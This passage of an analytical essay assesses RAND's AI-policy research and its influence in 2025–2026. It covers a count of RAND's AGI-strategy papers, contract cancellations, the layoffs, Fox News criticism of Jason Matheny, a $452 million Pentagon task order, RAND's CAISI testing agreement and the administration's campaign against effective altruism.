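| Stability between rivals, including agreements | 4 | Kreps and colleagues; Mazarr and colleagues (withdrawn); Root; Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* |
| Describing or assessing the problem | 4 | Mitre; Cibralic; the extinction study; the report on who might govern AGI |
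| Competing with China | 3 | The paper on the right race; the wargame; the study of how technology spreads |
| Comparing several strategies | 2 | Mazarr and Agachi; the superintelligence paper |
| Deterrence by sabotage | 1 | Rehman and colleagues |
| Winning a sprint to AGI | 0 | |
| A halt or slowdown | 0 | |

The count does not support the strong form of the criticism. None of the 20 works is mainly a case for building AGI as fast as possible, and more of them deal with stability than with beating China. Including the chip research would add to the competitive side, and someone else might classify a few of the works differently, but these changes would probably not reverse the result.

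The sample gives more support to a milder criticism, that RAND has neglected the question of how to slow AI down. A moratorium is one of seven strategies in the superintelligence paper, but no work in the sample is mainly about slowing down. The largest group is about preparation, which suits a defense institute because it requires no negotiation with Beijing and no limits on American companies. RAND's researchers may have avoided the subject because they think slowing down is impossible, because no client would ask for such work, or because they expect that officials would stop listening. The count can't distinguish between these reasons. The gap is still odd, because RAND once worked out in detail how to fight a nuclear war. It could presumably do the same for a two-year pause, including what inspectors would need to see, what the delay would cost, and what to do if China cheated.

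## 2025–2026: RAND under an administration hostile to its donor's outlook

When Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, many former colleagues of Jason Matheny and Jeff Alstott, who had both come to RAND from the Biden White House, left office. RAND's influence on AI should have fallen sharply if officials had listened because they knew these two men, but survived if they had listened because RAND had been advising the armed forces since the 1940s. Over the next two years, RAND kept its defense business and a working connection with the government's AI testers, but there is little public sign that the White House wanted its advice on AI as it had in 2023.

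Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, his first day in office, ending the reporting rules for the largest models that RAND staff had helped draft. Three days later he signed "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", an order directing officials to identify anything agencies had done under Biden's order that might hold the industry back. The revocation is weak evidence about RAND's standing, because Trump had promised it during his campaign and canceled dozens of Biden's other orders the same day. It was still a loss for RAND and its donor, since Biden's order was the clearest case of RAND's AI work influencing federal policy.

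Other setbacks followed, but only one of them singled out RAND, and it came from a news outlet.

| Date | What happened | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump revokes the executive order | Biden's AI policy |
| February 2025 | Homeland Security cancels a RAND study | Contracts across the government |
| July 2025 | The Pentagon stops sending officials to think tank events | All think tanks |
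| September 2025 | Fox News portrays Matheny as an obstacle to Trump's AI plans | Matheny and RAND |
| October 2025 | RAND lays off 192 people | None (RAND's own decision) |
| September 2026 | Officials attack effective altruism | The movement and people who want AI to slow down |

RAND's October 2025 withdrawal of its China report might also belong on the list, but nobody has shown that an official asked for the withdrawal.

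### Canceled work and new orders

In early 2025 Trump told agencies to end contracts related to diversity programs and to review others with the help of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), his cost-cutting office. GAO found that each part of Homeland Security identified contracts it could do without, and the deputy secretary had to approve the cancellations.

One of RAND's studies was on the list. In August 2024 the department's cybersecurity agency had ordered research on how climate change might affect essential services, for up to $2.6 million. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, shows that the agency ended the study on February 7, 2025, more than a year early, with about half of that sum unused. The study was unrelated to AI, and the agency probably ended it because its title cited a Biden order on climate change.

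The same department soon gave RAND new work. In May 2025 the Federal Protective Service, which guards federal buildings, ordered an analysis of its alarm and dispatch centers for up to $1.8 million. The order's title in HigherGov includes a claimed exception to the DOGE rules. In June the department's science directorate placed another order, worth up to $1.5 million according to HigherGov. Three orders are too few to show whether RAND gained or lost business overall, but they are hard to reconcile with a ban on RAND.

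RAND was still worried enough to hire a lobbying firm, Mercury Public Affairs, in June 2025, after relying on its own staff for most of the previous two decades. Legis1, a site that tracks lobbying, lists three people on the account, including Bryan Lanza, a former senior adviser to Trump's 2024 campaign. The registration covered only homeland security research, and RAND ended the arrangement on May 1, 2026, without any visible result, according to Legis1. How much RAND paid is unclear, because Mercury Public Affairs (2026) amended its filing for the last quarter of 2025 to report no activity, while Legis1 lists a fee of $130,000 for that period.

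RAND's hiring of a lobbyist from the president's campaign is a small piece of evidence that it doubted its reputation would be enough, at least at Homeland Security. The filings do not mention AI.

### The layoffs

On October 21, 2025, RAND dismissed more than 11 percent of its staff worldwide, according to Briefly's *California-based RAND Corp. cuts 11% of its workforce*. Of the 192 people dismissed, 73 worked at the Santa Monica headquarters. Casuso (2025) reports in *RAND Lays Off Local Workers* that the local cuts covered 43 job titles and included seven policy analysts, five policy researchers and three engineers. RAND's spokesman, Jeremy Rawitch, called the decision "difficult but necessary" and said that RAND was "returning to staffing levels of a few years ago".

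Rawitch did not blame the government. Federal agencies supply most of RAND's income, so their cuts probably played some part. But RAND's revenue from contracts and grants had held steady in the fiscal year that ended three weeks earlier. RAND may have expected losses later, or it may have hired more people than it could keep.

Research contractors with no known part in the dispute over AI also suffered. RTI, a large nonprofit institute in North Carolina, estimated that lost federal funding would reduce its operating revenue by more than 30 percent. EdNC, a news site in the state, reported that one round of cuts at RTI affected 340 people in the United States. The Institute for Defense Analyses, the federal center most like RAND's, stood to lose work when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth shrank the Pentagon's weapons testing office, although CBS News reported at the time that the institute had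 not dismissed anyone. RAND did not do visibly worse than institutes like these, although it should have if the administration had wanted to punish it for its views on AI.

RAND also does not seem to have directed the cuts at its AI work. It had opened its AI center, CAST, three weeks earlier, and much of the center's money came from donors.

### Fewer chances to meet officials

In July 2025 the Pentagon withdrew its speakers from the annual Aspen Security Forum, then suspended attendance at think tank events. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it would vet every event to avoid lending its name to organizations that "run counter to the values of this administration". Bertuca's *DOD reviews participation in all think-tank events* (2025) describes the vetting as a check on political alignment. Axios' *The Pentagon's dramatic divorce from D.C. orthodoxy* (2025) took the policy as a sign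 that the Pentagon would distrust outside experts, and noted that officials preferred friendlier outlets such as Steve Bannon's "War Room".

Hegseth later issued a memo on which events officials could attend and what they could say there. It covered every event the US government did not organize, but still did not list the banned events. Harici's *Pentagon tightens rules for officials speaking at think tank events*, which relays Politico's account, mentions complaints from academics and allied countries about the original limits.

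The limits on events applied to every think tank, but they probably did more damage to the RAND research Open Philanthropy had funded than to the research the Pentagon had ordered. An official who orders a study from RAND's National Defense Research Institute (NDRI) has to talk to the researchers, and no rule about conferences prevents that. When a donor funds the work and no official has ordered it, the researchers depend more on panels, workshops and informal conversations to find readers in government, and these became harder to arrange.

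### Fox News calls Matheny a "doomsayer"

In September 2025, the week Trump met technology executives at the White House, Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* presented Matheny as a possible source of "friction" for the president's AI plans. The main accusation came from an unnamed former Defense Department official, who said that Matheny, since his 2017 talk to effective altruists, had been "very deliberate about inserting personnel who share his AI-doomerism worldview" into government and its contractors.

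Matheny did urge altruists to take government jobs, but he gave the talk in public while running an intelligence research agency in the first Trump administration, and "infiltrate" is the former official's word for what he recommended. Fox News had weaker evidence that RAND was still pushing for regulation. It quoted two social media posts, one about AI changing the economics of cybersecurity and the other about people turning to chatbots for mental health support, and neither quotation mentions regulation or the end of the world.

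RAND's spokesperson replied that the idea of AI as an existential threat was "not the lens" through which the institute approached the subject. The spokesperson said much of its analysis dealt with key parts of Trump's AI Action Plan, which the White House had published in July, such as tests of AI systems, secure data centers, energy for AI, cybersecurity and biosecurity. Matheny accepted that the new administration might have different views, and he wanted to help it "shape policies to advance the United States' interests."

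The list was accurate, and much of that work suited both the donor and the new administration. But the reply omitted RAND's study of whether AI could cause human extinction, published only a few months earlier, and Matheny's 2023 recommendation to license advanced AI.

Fox News quoted no current official, and nothing in its article shows that the White House was considering action against RAND. The article matters for how independent RAND appears. Readers who had never heard of Open Philanthropy now knew RAND as the home of a movement the president's supporters disliked.

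### Whether RAND changed what it wrote

Some of RAND's language did move toward the administration's. *Improving Government Efficiency* presents RAND's ordinary research as a source of savings. RAND's website also adopted "Department of War", a secondary name for the Defense Department under one of Trump's executive orders, as Gallo notes. Using the name is a small concession, since RAND is a contractor and its client prefers it.

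Legis1 reads another publication, RAND's *Saving the Government Money* (2025), as a direct appeal to a skeptical administration. Among other things, it credits RAND's homeland security center with recommending at least $4 billion in savings from a review of more than $50 billion in claims. RAND published it on January 15, five days before Trump took office, when cuts were widely expected, so the timing may have been convenient. But RAND describes it as a long-running series, and did not invent the argument for Trump.

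RAND's AI research shows less sign of caution. In *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a policy newsletter issue published three months after the Fox News article, RAND openly asked whether countries should compete or cooperate over the technology. Its paper on strategies for superintelligence, which listed a global moratorium as an option, came out on September 15, 2026, the day after Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. An institute trying to avoid the president's attention would have waited a few weeks. Researchers may still have dropped or softened other projects without anyone outside RAND knowing.

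### The $452 million task order

In July 2026, the Pentagon awarded RAND's NDRI a task order worth $452.5 million, or $985.6 million if the department exercises every option. The award is the strongest evidence that RAND remained welcome there. The official notice, which ClearanceJobs reprinted in *Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above*, describes the work as research, analysis, models, simulations and wargames that help the institute's sponsors plan policies and programs.

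The $452 million task order looks like a renewal. GovConWire's *RAND NDRI Lands $452M WHS Task Order for Defense Research & Analysis* mentions a 2021 contract worth up to $417 million over up to five years. The new figure is about 8 percent higher, less than inflation since then. The notice gives a completion date of August 1, 2026, which is almost certainly a mistake, because RAND would have had to do more than a year's worth of federal business in a few weeks. If the order runs for about five years like its predecessor, it comes to roughly $90 million a year.

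For several reasons, the order is poor evidence about whether anyone at the Pentagon listens to RAND on AI:

- The notice does not mention AI. NDRI's work under the earlier contract ranged from weapons buying to the Navy's and Marine Corps' problems, and RAND could fill the new one with studies like these.
- The Pentagon committed no money when it made the award. The $452.5 million is a ceiling, and officials will add funds as they order particular studies.
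- Because the sponsor approves every study, a department that did not want RAND's views on AI could keep NDRI busy for years without asking for them.
- Gifts from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, pay for separate work, which this order does not touch.

The order shows that the department had not cut RAND off, even though it had spent a year treating think tanks with suspicion and RAND's president had been in the news as a "doomsayer". To replace NDRI, the department would have had to find another institute with cleared staff who knew its data. This access belongs to RAND as an institution, and it lasted because the Pentagon needed it.

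Some of RAND's defense research concerns AI. For example, its national security division has published a research agenda on what AI means for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear defense. But the division also works for the State Department, allied countries and foundations, so the agenda's title does not prove that a Pentagon office requested it.

### Who still listened to RAND on AI

Congress was still willing to hear from RAND on AI, at least early in Trump's second term. In March 2025, two months after Trump revoked Biden's AI order, RAND's Jim Mitre testified on artificial general intelligence to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Mike Rounds, a Republican. The Washington Times (2025), a conservative newspaper, covered his warning about "wonder weapons" without treating it as alarmism. Mitre was a good choice of witness because he had directed work on the National Defense Strategy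 in Trump's first term, whereas Matheny and Alstott had served Biden.

RAND researchers also continued to testify on other subjects. In May 2025, Lisa Saum-Manning spoke to the Senate Armed Services Committee about American weapons sales abroad, drawing on a year of research and interviews with more than 100 people involved in the sales. But committees choose their own witnesses, so an invitation to testify is not evidence of White House interest.

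The best evidence from inside the administration comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose AI Safety Institute the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In slides for its outside advisers, dated March 27, 2026, NIST (2026) lists RAND among the organizations with which CAISI has research or data agreements. The list also includes Carnegie Mellon University, the company Scale AI, and METR, which is RAND's partner in the Canary testing program.

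Under such agreements, CAISI can use private tests, share its improved versions of them, and obtain private data on how AI is spreading. NIST does not specify what RAND provides or when its agreement began. RAND may have signed it while Biden was president, but the Trump administration had kept it for 14 months. CAISI tests models for dangerous abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology, which are close to what RAND had been studying with its donors' money.

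This access is real and on the right subject, but fairly modest. The tests and data seem to go mostly from outside organizations to the government. Under a different kind of agreement, leading AI companies give CAISI privileged access to their models before release and let it try to break their safeguards. Nothing in the slides suggests that RAND shares that access. Supplying a test also gives RAND much less influence than drafting part of an executive order would.

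The AI Action Plan gave RAND another opportunity. One of its more than 90 recommendations calls for technical standards for highly secure AI data centers. Defense and intelligence agencies and NIST were to write them with industry and, "as appropriate, relevant Federally Funded Research and Development Centers". RAND was an obvious candidate because it runs four such centers and had already proposed security levels for model weights. But the recommendation doesn't name any center, and MITRE or the Software Engineering Institute could also make a good case. In March 2026 NIST was still planning a workshop, a review of gaps in existing standards, and meetings with AI companies and think tanks.

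RAND's leadership also included people Republicans knew. In April 2026 its trustees included Matthew Pottinger, who was deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. But he resigned after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, so the connection may not have helped RAND much in Trump's second term.

### The campaign against effective altruism

In September 2026 several leading figures in AI called for slower development, and the administration responded by attacking effective altruism, which it blamed for such ideas. "Americanism, not effective altruism," the Defense Department posted on X. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of its research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian." David Sacks, a Trump adviser who formerly ran the White House's AI policy, said that groups with ties to effective altruism belonged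 to a "Doomer Industrial Complex." Scribner (2026) collected these remarks for Axios in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, and Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, described the effort as casting effective altruists as the enemy.

None of these remarks mentions RAND. Scribner cites Coefficient Giving's reported $30 million donation to OpenAI in 2017 as an example of the movement's role in AI. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, also quotes Hegseth accusing effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission". That complaint fits a company that sets conditions on how the military uses its products better than an institute that writes studies for the military.

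Sacks's phrase is loose enough to include RAND, and anyone applying it that way could cite the $42 million in gifts for AI work. Officials seem to have found companies that wanted to slow down more useful targets, since those companies were a direct obstacle to Trump's policy, while RAND was an adviser the Pentagon had just rehired.

The campaign did not obviously persuade the public. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. But RAND needed officials' trust more than voters'. A civil servant who saw the department's posts might reasonably hesitate before inviting Matheny to a meeting on AI, even if nobody had told them not to.

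### Late 2026

By then the administration had begun to accept some of what the movement wanted. In early June 2026, Trump signed an executive order and a national security memorandum on AI, after what *Trump's New AI Policies* (Fedasiuk and Parcover, 2026) describes as months of resisting federal oversight. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the memorandum called for closer partnerships with AI companies and told agencies to guard leading models and their data centers from foreign adversaries. RAND had been publishing on that last problem since 2023, but so many people shared the concern by 2026 that the overlap does not prove RAND's influence.

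CAISI also widened its testing in 2026, adding agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to those it had with OpenAI and Anthropic. CIO Dive reports that the government can evaluate these companies' models before and after public release. In 2023 Alstott had asked the Senate for independent checks before, during and after training. The agreements cover part of that, but the companies entered into them voluntarily.

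Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that in August the White House was working with AI companies on safety measures that it kept secret, while lawmakers criticized its strategy as "ad-hoc". This arrangement was unpromising for a think tank, because officials who can ask the developers directly and have their own testers at CAISI need less outside help understanding the technology than the Biden White House probably did in 2023.

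In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the White House's AI policy. The job covers broad questions of domestic technology and the economy as well as security (DiMolfetta 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). RAND has worked for intelligence agencies for decades, and Matheny used to run IARPA, which is part of Clayton's office. There is no public evidence that Clayton has asked for RAND's advice on AI.

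Reuters reported in early November that Trump had said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. Officials who want guardrails without robust regulation will have to settle practical questions, such as which tests a model should face and how securely a company must store its weights. RAND has years of work on model testing and detailed proposals for securing weights. An official in this administration who used that work would have good reason not to credit RAND.
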